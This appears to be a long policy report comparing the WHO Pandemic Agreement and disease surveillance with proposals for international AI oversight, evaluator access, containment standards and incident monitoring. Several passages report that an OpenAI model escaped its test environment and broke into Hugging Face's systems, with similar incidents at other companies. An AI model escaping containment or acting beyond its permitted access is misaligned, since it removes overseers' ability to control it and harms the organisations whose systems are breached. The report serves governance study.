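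The firmest obligations would fall on companies. A manufacturer that signed with WHO would owe a specific share of its production under a binding contract, while governments mostly promise to encourage and cooperate. These contracts may be the most transferable idea in the treaty, because AI companies could sign similar ones.

The text also does much to reassure people who fear for national sovereignty. Its first listed principle is the right of states to make their own laws. Article 22 states that nothing in the agreement allows WHO to change a country's laws or to require countries to ban travellers, mandate vaccination or impose lockdowns. The negotiators had political reasons to spell this out. Gript, an Irish news site, reports that critics saw the vague wording of early drafts as a threat to freedom of expression and civil liberties.

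None of this kept the United States involved. Rebel News reports that the US government says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. The US takes no part in the annex talks and is instead signing bilateral agreements, some of which exchange health aid for pathogen data. Moon compares these deals to termites in a house still under construction. A country that gets aid now for its data may see less reason to hold out for a share of vaccines that don't exist yet. An American drug company could presumably still sign a contract with WHO, but the US government would have no treaty duty to encourage it.

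### What countries could trade over AI

The exchange in Article 12 depends on each side having something the other needs. New pathogens often appear in poorer countries, while most of the companies able to turn a sample into a vaccine are in richer ones. A government with an outbreak therefore has some bargaining power, at least until it shares the sample.

A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the frontier AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They also earn much of the profit and employ many of the people who know how to make the systems safer. If a frontier model is the counterpart of a pathogen sample, then the country that holds the sample also holds the vaccine. Bangladesh would suffer along with everyone else if a frontier model caused a global disaster, but it has no such model to withhold, so an AI treaty would need a different trade from samples for vaccines.

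Giving evaluators access to a model is probably the closest equivalent to sharing a pathogen sample. A developer would let foreign government experts test a model before release, so they could look for dangerous abilities and prepare their own defences. In return, the developer would get their findings. Both sides would benefit, but the developer would benefit less, because it can often find other good testers at home.

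Incident data would be easier to share fairly than vaccines. A vaccine dose can go to only one person, so countries fight over how to divide the supply. A developer that works out how an agent escaped its restrictions can easily send the explanation and the fix to all other developers. Countries without AI companies would also have data to contribute, because some of the damage happens on their computers. However, a precise account of a flaw is useful to attackers until everyone has fixed it. Pathogen samples pose a similar problem, since they can help both vaccine makers and weapon makers.

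Computing power is the closest match to vaccine doses. It is scarce and divisible, so a treaty could oblige large AI companies to reserve a fixed share for safety researchers or for poorer countries. However, donated vaccines also protect the donor by slowing the spread of the disease, whereas donated computing power might help someone in the recipient country build a dangerous system. The donor could reduce this danger by lending time in its own supervised data centres, but the recipients might complain, with some justification, that their access was a favour the donor could withdraw.

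In return, the recipients could agree not to build or host frontier systems outside the treaty's rules. This exchange would resemble the nuclear non-proliferation bargain more than Article 12. Under that bargain, countries that give up nuclear weapons are promised access to civilian nuclear technology. The exchange would also leave the leading countries with fewer competitors, which they might want.

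Countries without frontier AI may get their best leverage from their customers. Love's proposal could be adapted so that any company selling a frontier model in the member countries had to sign a contract allowing outside tests and requiring incident reports. This could work without the American government if the member markets were too large for companies to abandon. But Shashikant's objection about timing is even stronger for AI, because by the time a company wants to sell a model, it has finished training it and has probably used it internally for months. The loss-of-control scenario from Wasil and colleagues begins during that period, before there is any product to put conditions on.

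### When Britain lost its early access

Britain recently experienced the risk of depending on another country for access to AI models. Its AI Security Institute, a government agency founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release under voluntary arrangements with developers. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but had not been able to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 when that model launched on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model.

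Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain their newest models until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and added that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It isn't certain that this request caused the Mythos 5.1 refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, but ITPro treats the two as separate setbacks for the institute.

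The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. He had lobbied for the change, and he partly credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

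The American argument for going first has some merit. A model good at finding security flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed theirs, and each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. A government with a new pathogen might similarly want to protect its own population before it sends samples abroad. In both cases, though, everyone else has less time to prepare.

Britain regained its access because it had unusual advantages. It is a close American ally, and it had a king who could host the summit. Its institute is also the best-funded agency of its kind, so it could offer the developers useful tests. Most countries have none of these advantages, and Washington can still withdraw Britain's access again. Poorer countries want contracts in the PABS annex to avoid depending on goodwill in this way.

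Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global AI principles, and plans to make this the main subject of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies. LBC expects friction with Trump, who has promised to resist attempts to rein in AI. Britain would also be in a slightly awkward position as a broker because it relies on one of the parties for its own access.

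### Whether an AI treaty could take the same route

The Pandemic Agreement can be read as good news. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) points out that WHO's members worked until the last hour to amend the IHR in May 2024 and to adopt the agreement in May 2025. Both efforts succeeded. On this reading, missed deadlines are normal shortly before such talks end. Countries also adopted the treaty with no votes against it while the world's largest economy was leaving WHO. Someone quoted in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* called it "a spot of light in an otherwise dark geopolitical environment".

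The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a partly useful model for an AI treaty. The talks show that governments with bitter grievances will keep negotiating for years, and that the effort can survive the withdrawal of one power. But governments adopted the agreement in May 2025 only after softening the duties and postponing the main dispute. AI negotiators would have much less room to do either. The hardest questions would be what companies may build and who may inspect them, and a treaty that postponed those would contain little else of value. The absence of the United States would also do far more damage to an AI treaty than it did to the pandemic agreement, as it would to an AI alarm.

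The opposite reading is that AI is moving too quickly for a treaty of this kind. Nearly five years after the decision to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, no country can yet sign or ratify it. In September 2026 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI together launched at least four new models. The working group met from 14 to 18 September and again from 2 November. Between those meetings, the American request to withhold models from Britain became public and the administration dropped it.

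The delay is strong evidence against relying on a global treaty for the next few years of AI, but weaker evidence against having one at all, because an AI treaty might avoid what caused it. Much of the delay comes from bargaining among nearly all the world's governments over how to distribute scarce products. An agreement to test models and report incidents could, like an AI alarm, start with the few countries that host frontier developers. It could leave the question of sharing computing power for later, though other countries would have reason to resent that.

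A treaty is slower to agree than an informal understanding, but it also lasts longer. A country that joins the Pandemic Agreement can't give notice of withdrawal for two years, and its withdrawal takes effect only a year after that. A similar clause on evaluators would have given Britain at least three years of access that Washington couldn't lawfully cancel by sending a request to two companies. The treaty also has a faster process for technical matters. Once it is in force, its parties can decide that a new scientific or technical annex will bind every party that doesn't object within six months, an opt-out rule like that of the IHR. AI negotiators could use the same rule to update the list of dangerous abilities that developers must test for, which would otherwise be out of date by the time sixty countries had ratified it.

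Governments don't have to wait for the legal process either. When the assembly adopted the agreement, it urged countries to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurred before the treaty took effect. AI developers and their governments could make a similar interim promise on the day talks began. The promise would be worth about as much as Britain's arrangement was in September, but evaluators could use it until a treaty took effect.

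If an AI treaty opened for signature before its hardest annex was ready, countries that host frontier developers could join, take credit for joining, and never agree to the inspections. Countries without such developers would have given up the one moment when their signatures gave them leverage. Opening early would still be the most tempting shortcut, because ratification could begin years sooner.

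## Proposals for an international AI body like the WHO

WHO runs both the IHR and the Pandemic Agreement. AI has no such organisation, and in the autumn of 2026 politicians and scientists called for one with new urgency. Some wanted a body modelled on disease control and others one modelled on nuclear inspection, and the two models differ substantially.

### What WHO can and can't do

WHO has roughly five jobs in dealing with outbreaks. It sets standards, such as those for classifying diseases and running laboratories safely. It pools information. For example, influenza laboratories around the world send it virus samples all year, and its experts use them to recommend strains for the next flu vaccine. It raises the alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It coordinates the response, usually by sending specialists and supplies and giving advice. It also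 helps countries with weak health systems train staff and equip laboratories, and those countries may well value this help most.

WHO has limited powers. It can't investigate inside a country without the government's permission, which can be partial, and it can't make a government follow its advice. In early 2021 an international team that WHO had assembled went to Wuhan to study the origins of COVID-19. Chinese officials gave the team summaries of the earliest cases but not the raw patient data it had asked for, and WHO couldn't compel them to provide it.

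WHO also lacks secure funding. In recent years membership fees have covered less than a fifth of its budget. Governments and foundations give most of the rest voluntarily and often specify how WHO must use it. WHO's priorities therefore partly follow those of its donors, and if a large donor such as the United States leaves, nobody is obliged to replace the money.

The rule about inspections has a small exception. Two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, still hold smallpox virus, and WHO teams regularly visit them to check their safety, with both governments' agreement. Of all WHO's work, these visits are probably the most like supervising an AI company, because people are deliberately keeping something dangerous and the inspectors check whether it could get out.

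### Four proposals

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) is the most detailed plan. It came in November 2025 from an expert group of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation close to the Chinese government, and many of its contributors are from Chinese universities and technology companies. The paper examines how governments cooperate on nuclear safety, climate change, trade, public health, aviation and shipping. From WHO and the IHR it takes early warning, fast sharing of information and quick coordination between countries. It also cautions that AI governance "cannot simply replicate" existing institutions, because AI acts autonomously, keeps changing and reaches into every sector. It slightly overstates WHO's powers by crediting it with emergency quarantine, which WHO can recommend but can't impose.

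In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue more broadly that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that called for an international AI safety body in May 2023. She repeated the call after the Seoul summit a year later, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. On their page *artificial intelligence*, The Elders ask governments to work towards a "global norm-setting body", which would copy WHO's work on standards. Üzümcü's former organisation has stronger powers, since it sends inspectors into chemical plants.

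The proposal with the most political support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched on 21 September 2026. It had signatures from 20 countries at its launch. Several news reports said 22, which is the number of signatures and includes two from Finland and one from the president of the European Commission. The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

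The statement uses a cautious verb, "explore". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement binds nobody, creates no agency and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers also decided not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. That presumably made the statement easier to sign.

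On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower aim. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of containment failures. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, developers would have to report every failure to the body, which would eventually make it public. The letter followed an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents.

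### Which functions they would copy

Almost all the proposals would start with standards. The scientists are the most specific, saying that developers should first run frontier models under independent oversight on "air-gapped" machines, which have no connection to outside networks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group wants standards bodies to review AI safety rules on a fixed schedule and the major economies to accept each other's test results for high-risk uses.

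Some of what these proposals call for already exists. Several governments have set up AI institutes like Britain's, and in November 2024 the United States launched an international network of them, which has since run joint tests of AI agents. But the institutes have no common rules that developers must follow. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (ARY News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026). The institutes can also test only what companies and their governments let them see, as Britain found in September.

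Some doubt that new international standards are necessary. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, considers the EU's own AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If they are right, companies could fix much of the problem now without any new organisation. The case for a shared standard is that a careful company loses time to rivals that take fewer precautions, and a rule that covers them all would remove that disadvantage.

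The UN has gone furthest in pooling information, at least the kind that doesn't need to be shared quickly. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Rafizadeh, in *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’*, reports the panel's warning that AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The panel's work is closer to that of the UN's climate panel, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group also cites as a model, than to WHO's. Such a panel can inform governments about the state of the science, but it has no stream of reports from laboratories and couldn't alert them promptly to an incident. The scientists' registry would supply those reports. Public databases of AI incidents also exist, but they can't include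 what companies don't disclose.

In the September call's version of the alarm, states would meet when an AI system crossed a capability threshold, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. That would suit loss of control, provided that someone defines the threshold and the developer admits that its system has crossed it.

Some developers have since promised to give warnings. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron held a meeting in Paris and online that produced the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, as signatories. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, provide early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the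 AI* (2026) counts only seven companies and reports that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments hadn't signed.

The Chinese-led plan goes much further than the others on coordinating a response. It calls for countries to be able to act together quickly to suspend hazardous research, restrict the movement of money and technology, or halt a dangerous deployment. WHO has no comparable powers. The UN Security Council could in theory order some of these measures, but the United States and China each have a veto, and an order to stop a frontier project would almost certainly affect one of them. The Council discussed the existential risks of AI in September, but a former OECD chief of staff complains in IPS Journal that its peace and security mandate kept the discussion narrow, and that many members didn't want it to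 intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

Help for weaker states may determine which countries join an international AI body, even if it looks like the least urgent of WHO's functions to anyone worried about a catastrophe. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries suspected AI safety was "a way to prevent access" to the technology, like another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Their suspicion had some basis. A UN advisory body counted seven major AI governance initiatives in 2024, and only seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all of them, while 118 had taken part in none. Dwan thinks more governments now accept the need to talk about safety.

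Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group would offer such countries development funds, special bonds and debt relief for those that meet agreed targets. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power. The leaders who signed the September call want every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. In health, money for a poor country's laboratories protects everyone, because the next outbreak may start there. The next frontier model probably won't be built in a poor country, so training evaluators in Nairobi would do little to prevent an accident in California. It would still be worth doing, because it would help Kenya to protect its own hospitals and power stations.

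An AI body would also have WHO's funding problem, but worse, because the obvious voluntary donors are the companies it would supervise and the governments that host them. Narrow projects can avoid this problem. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* reports that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all helped to fund a new UN research centre on AI, peace and security. These governments might be less willing to pay for people who could stop their own projects.

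According to the IPS Journal article, a lack of national counterparts could hamper an international AI body just as much. WHO deals with health ministries, and the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, works because its members do similar jobs in their own countries. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries can't investigate or punish companies. An international official with an urgent warning might therefore have no one to contact who could act on it.

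### A health agency or an inspectorate

Stubb and Støre have compared their proposed AI body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than the WHO. InfoCom reports that Stubb would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, though he has left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre also made the IAEA comparison.

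IAEA inspectors visit civil nuclear sites, such as power plants and research reactors, to check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't moving material into military programmes. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls this work extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. The agency caught several other countries breaking the rules and helped reverse the violations, though not in North Korea.

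WHO deals mostly with hazards that arise in nature, while the IAEA deals with one that people make on purpose. A government with an outbreak is a victim that usually wants the outbreak to end and may need help, so an agency that relies on cooperation can achieve a lot. But a government may be hiding a weapons programme, so the IAEA can't rely on its word alone.

Companies build frontier AI systems on purpose, so AI resembles nuclear technology more than disease. A WHO for AI would depend on what those companies chose to report, and it would be useless for enforcing a ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban now, which would require someone to check that no one was building superintelligence.

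But a company that loses control of an agent may be as surprised as everyone else, unlike a government with a secret bomb programme. An inspector looking for a hidden project at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack might have found nothing, while one who examined the test environment might have noticed that a model could get out of it. The smallpox visits are a better precedent here than the search for diverted uranium, and such an inspector could use the scientists' containment standards as a benchmark.

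The IAEA would also be hard to copy because its inspections fall mainly on countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only on terms they choose. An AI agency built the same way would inspect countries without frontier developers, such as Norway and Kenya, and leave most frontier developers uninspected. An effective AI agency has to focus on the countries where most frontier developers are based, so it needs the consent of the United States and China.

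AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and put cameras in a storage hall, but an AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Advanced chips are easier to count, but a count would show only how much computing a company could do. The same chips can run a harmless chatbot one week and train a dangerous system the next. Inspectors would therefore need access to records of what the chips were doing, which companies regard as their most valuable secrets.

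One agency can combine the two patterns. The IAEA also has a statutory mandate to promote peaceful nuclear energy, and it gives its members technical assistance, much as WHO does. Developing countries might accept AI inspectors more readily from an agency that also provided computing power and training.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Many people doubt that governments will create any of this in normal times. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that a worldwide AI regulator is unwise and unlikely to work, since no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries press ahead. The Trump administration seems to share the doubt. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand".

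If this is right, only a disaster could change the calculation, and history gives some support to the idea. The IPS Journal article notes that governments quickly founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. They also agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. In *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, Hermer, until recently Britain's attorney general, observes that the danger of AI gained attention in public debate only after the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher.

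That attack was a small crisis, and the four months after it are a rough test of the theory. The September call, the American-Chinese incident channel, the scientists' letter and the Paris call all came in that period, but none gave anyone the power to inspect a company. A supporter of the theory could fairly reply that the crisis wasn't big enough.

Governments that wait for a shock before acting cannot choose how large it will be. In *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?*, Finkel writes that a government that waits is hoping for an event bad enough to force action but not catastrophic, such as a blackout across several states or a week in which nobody can withdraw money from a bank. He would much prefer to act first. Paul Shrivastava is co-president of the Club of Rome, a group that studies long-term global problems. In the group's *Global thought leaders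 call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, he argues that by the time a threat is undeniable, there is far less time left to do anything effective about it.

In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson compares waiting for an AI calamity to what happened with seatbelts, which became mandatory in the 1960s only after thousands of deaths. The comparison understates her case. Car deaths continued year after year, so a late seatbelt rule could still save most of the lives an earlier one would have, whereas a rule made after an AI system had escaped human control might save nobody.

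A crisis can also push countries apart. COVID-19 was a huge shock to global health, and within months the United States and China were blaming each other for it and the United States had given notice that it would leave WHO. An AI disaster that one of them blamed on the other could easily divide them in the same way.

The history of the International Health Regulations (IHR) suggests that governments can start work on new rules without waiting for a crisis, then use one to get them adopted if it comes. WHO's members asked for a revision of the old regulations in 1995, and the work had dragged on for eight years when SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The outbreak gave governments the will to act, and they adopted the new rules in 2005.

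Governments that want an AI body could do the same kind of work now, without waiting for the United States or China. They could agree on what counts as a containment failure, define the capability thresholds and train evaluators. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and handle incident reports, according to BetaKit. Støre hopes that the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 in 2027 will take up the subject, because he finds both groups more focused than the UN.

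None of this would get an inspector into an American or Chinese data centre. After a serious accident, the host government might be even less willing to admit one, because the inspector's report could establish who was to blame. The right to inspect is therefore the part of the design that would benefit most from being agreed before such an accident, but the United States and China have shown the least interest in it.

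## Disease surveillance methods applied to AI incidents

Alarms, treaties and inspectorates are of little use unless somebody notices the problem first. Health agencies have spent decades learning to spot outbreaks in data that arrives late and misses many cases. Some AI researchers now want to apply the same methods to AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

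### How outbreaks come to light

Most surveillance starts with case reports from clinics and laboratories, which work well for known diseases, but laboratories can't routinely test for a disease nobody has identified. According to *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19*, clinicians are usually the first to notice a new disease, because they see familiar symptoms in unusual numbers, at the wrong time of year or in a more severe form. In December 2019, for example, doctors in Wuhan saw several patients with unexplained pneumonia who all worked at the same seafood market.

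Some laws now require companies to report serious AI incidents, which provides a partial counterpart to the case reports used in disease surveillance. There is no counterpart to the laboratory test that identifies the virus in a patient's specimen. A bank that finds an intruder in its network, for example, may never learn whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

Health agencies also look for outbreaks in the news, because local reporters often cover an outbreak before it is officially reported. ProMED, a free email service that the International Society for Infectious Diseases launched in 1994, relies on a worldwide network of experts who check and pass on reports. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada and WHO began building in 1997, combines software with human analysts. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*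 (Keller, Blench et al., 2009) describes how it worked at the time. Every 15 minutes the software collected news articles that matched set searches, about 4,000 a day, and scored them for relevance. It automatically published the articles with high scores. Analysts read the others and decided whether to publish them, dismiss them or send users an alert.

News scanning has a good record. WHO verified 578 outbreaks from July 1998 to August 2001, and GPHIN had picked up 56 per cent of them first. In November 2002 it flagged an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, in southern China, more than three months before WHO declared the SARS outbreak. (Keller and colleagues helped to build the systems they reviewed, but WHO did the verifying.)

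It also produces a lot of rumours. WHO checks them partly to spare countries the economic damage of false reports (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000, *Rumors of disease in the global village*). *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) found 371 ProMED reports of undiagnosed disease between 2007 and 2018, and only 34 per cent of them later got a diagnosis.

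The systems had mixed results for COVID-19. ProMED reported the Wuhan pneumonia on 30 December 2019, a day before the city's official notice. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) reports that two automated systems, HealthMap and PADI-web, found it only on the day of the notice, and credits ProMED's local experts for the difference. GPHIN's daily report of 31 December linked to an article about the outbreak (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2021). But GPHIN's staff never sent out an alert, though the network's own criteria called for one, according to testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada.

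The most developed AI surveillance relies on media reports. Contributors to the public AI Incident Database had compiled 1,200 incidents from these reports by October 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that also draws on the news. No equivalent of WHO checks these reports with the companies concerned, and the global registry that scientists want doesn't exist yet.

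Services like these also need steady funding. In August 2023, 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike, complaining of neglect by its parent society, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023). The society had begun moving to charge ProMED's 20,000 subscribers. ProMED survived and now lists team members in more than 24 countries. A volunteer AI database could easily run into the same trouble.

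A sentinel site is a clinic that an agency chooses to record every case of a condition, such as flu-like illness, and often to send in samples. This gives the agency complete data from a few places instead of patchy data from everywhere. The best locations depend on the purpose of the sites. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist quoted in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), says that a system for detecting new threats should oversample high-risk areas, whereas measuring the total burden of a disease requires a representative sample.

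AI has no sentinel network, though one would be fairly cheap to set up. A regulator could recruit a few dozen hospitals, banks and software firms to log every AI failure, however small, and how much they used AI. These logs would measure everyday harm, but to detect new dangers, the regulator would have to monitor the places where the most capable agents have the most freedom, many of which are inside the AI companies.

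Wastewater testing finds infections in people who never see a doctor. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage even though no doctor had reported a case of paralysis. The nearest AI equivalent is a company searching its own traffic for signs of misuse, but outsiders learn the results only if the company publishes them. The company also can't monitor openly published models that people run on their own machines.

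### Why a count is not a rate

The OECD monitor recorded about 400 incidents in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who present the nearly twentyfold rise as a sign that AI risks are accumulating. That may be true, but analysts can't infer it from the count. To find out whether AI became more dangerous, they need a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by an exposure denominator, a measure of use such as miles driven.

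Nobody has a good measure of how much AI use grew between 2019 and 2024. If use in 2019 is one unit, the rate that year was 400 incidents per unit. If use then grew twentyfold, the 2024 rate was 7,900 ÷ 20 = 395, so AI was about as dangerous per use as before. If use grew only fivefold, the 2024 rate was 7,900 ÷ 5 = 1,580, about four times the 2019 rate. If it grew fortyfold, the rate fell by about half.

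Delay and media attention distort the count further. If a tenth of the 2024 incidents hadn't yet reached the monitor at the time of the count, the full figure would be 7,900 ÷ 0.9, or about 8,800. Journalists also became much more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If they reported one incident in five in 2024 but only one in ten in 2019, the true totals would be about 44,000 in 2024 and 4,000 in 2019, an elevenfold rise. If AI use grew twentyfold over the same period, the incident rate would have fallen by almost half while the published count rose nearly twentyfold. These assumptions are invented, and different ones would make the rate rise.

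Counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The monitor's figure for 2024 alone is more than six times the total the AI Incident Database had collected by October 2025.

### Six phases and three corrections

The most thorough attempt to deal with these problems is by Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. During COVID-19, they point out, governments couldn't get precise case numbers in real time, so they made decisions according to the phase of the epidemic. They propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

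1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use, and there are no effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level, and countermeasures have not reduced it much.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
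6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, though the underlying danger remains.

A type of incident can also move back to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to guide spending. Abraham and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring may be enough for types of incident with few or no recorded cases. Rapid expansion, or a high rate that remains high, calls for immediate investigation.

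Before assigning a phase, the analysts correct the incident counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention. For delay, they measure how long past incidents took to reach the database and raise the latest months' counts to allow for incidents that haven't arrived yet. For exposure, they divide the counts by a measure of use. For media attention, they use Google searches for the topic to estimate how many extra reports publicity produces, and remove that effect. They then use statistical software to look for points where the corrected series shifts to a new level.

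### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check the method against better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. The average delay between an event and its report was 170 days. They then assigned each month one phase based on the database and another based on California's collision reports, and compared the two sets of phases over 85 months.

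The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of the months, or 13 out of 85. Given how often each phase appeared in the two series, pure luck would have produced a match in 9.7 per cent, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for luck in this way:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost no help in identifying the phase that California's records showed. Part of the mismatch was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, whereas California had at least one collision every month.

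The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows how news reports can mislead. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In California's records, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the risk appeared to rise because the suspension got so much press coverage.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat but the rate fell slightly, though the fall could be due to chance. The rate is rough because some of the incidents happened in other states, while the mileage covers only California.

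The researchers then read the database as experts would. They left out Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that risk depends mainly on how many cars are on the road. From the incident reports they identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its exit in October 2023. They judge that this reading found two of the most important shifts in risk, which the statistics had not shown.

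This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The same people had already analysed California's records, so the test wasn't blind, and they didn't convene an outside panel. They also acknowledge that the changes they identified were in how many cars were driving, not in how dangerous each car was.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are fake images, audio or video of people, made with AI. There is no official record of them to check against, and no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that users had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a software-sharing platform, giving older stars less weight. A star works like a bookmark, so it measures interest in a tool more than use of it. Many people star software they never run, and fraudsters have no reason to star the tools they use.

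The analysis covered 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. A statistical model estimated the number of incidents expected each month, based on the availability of tools, media attention and a general trend over time. The risk signal was the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents, so zero means that the two numbers were equal. The model linked a typical rise in Google searches to 88 per cent more incidents, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

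The signal shifted upwards in March 2022, almost a year before the raw count surged. It averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its whole-period mean over the next 43 months, and the researchers found no return to the earlier level. They call this an irreversible shift to an endemic problem.

The finding that deepfake risk rose in the early 2020s and stayed high held in most of the paper's checks, but the details are less certain. Other reasonable settings date the rise to September 2021 or February 2022. The 43 months are above the mean as a group, but a separate analysis put 13 of them in low-risk clusters. A finer division of the data suggests that the signal was back near its mean from February 2025, even though incidents were then at their highest, at about 13 a month. The researchers leave open whether the risk per tool had fallen or the stars had grown faster than real use.

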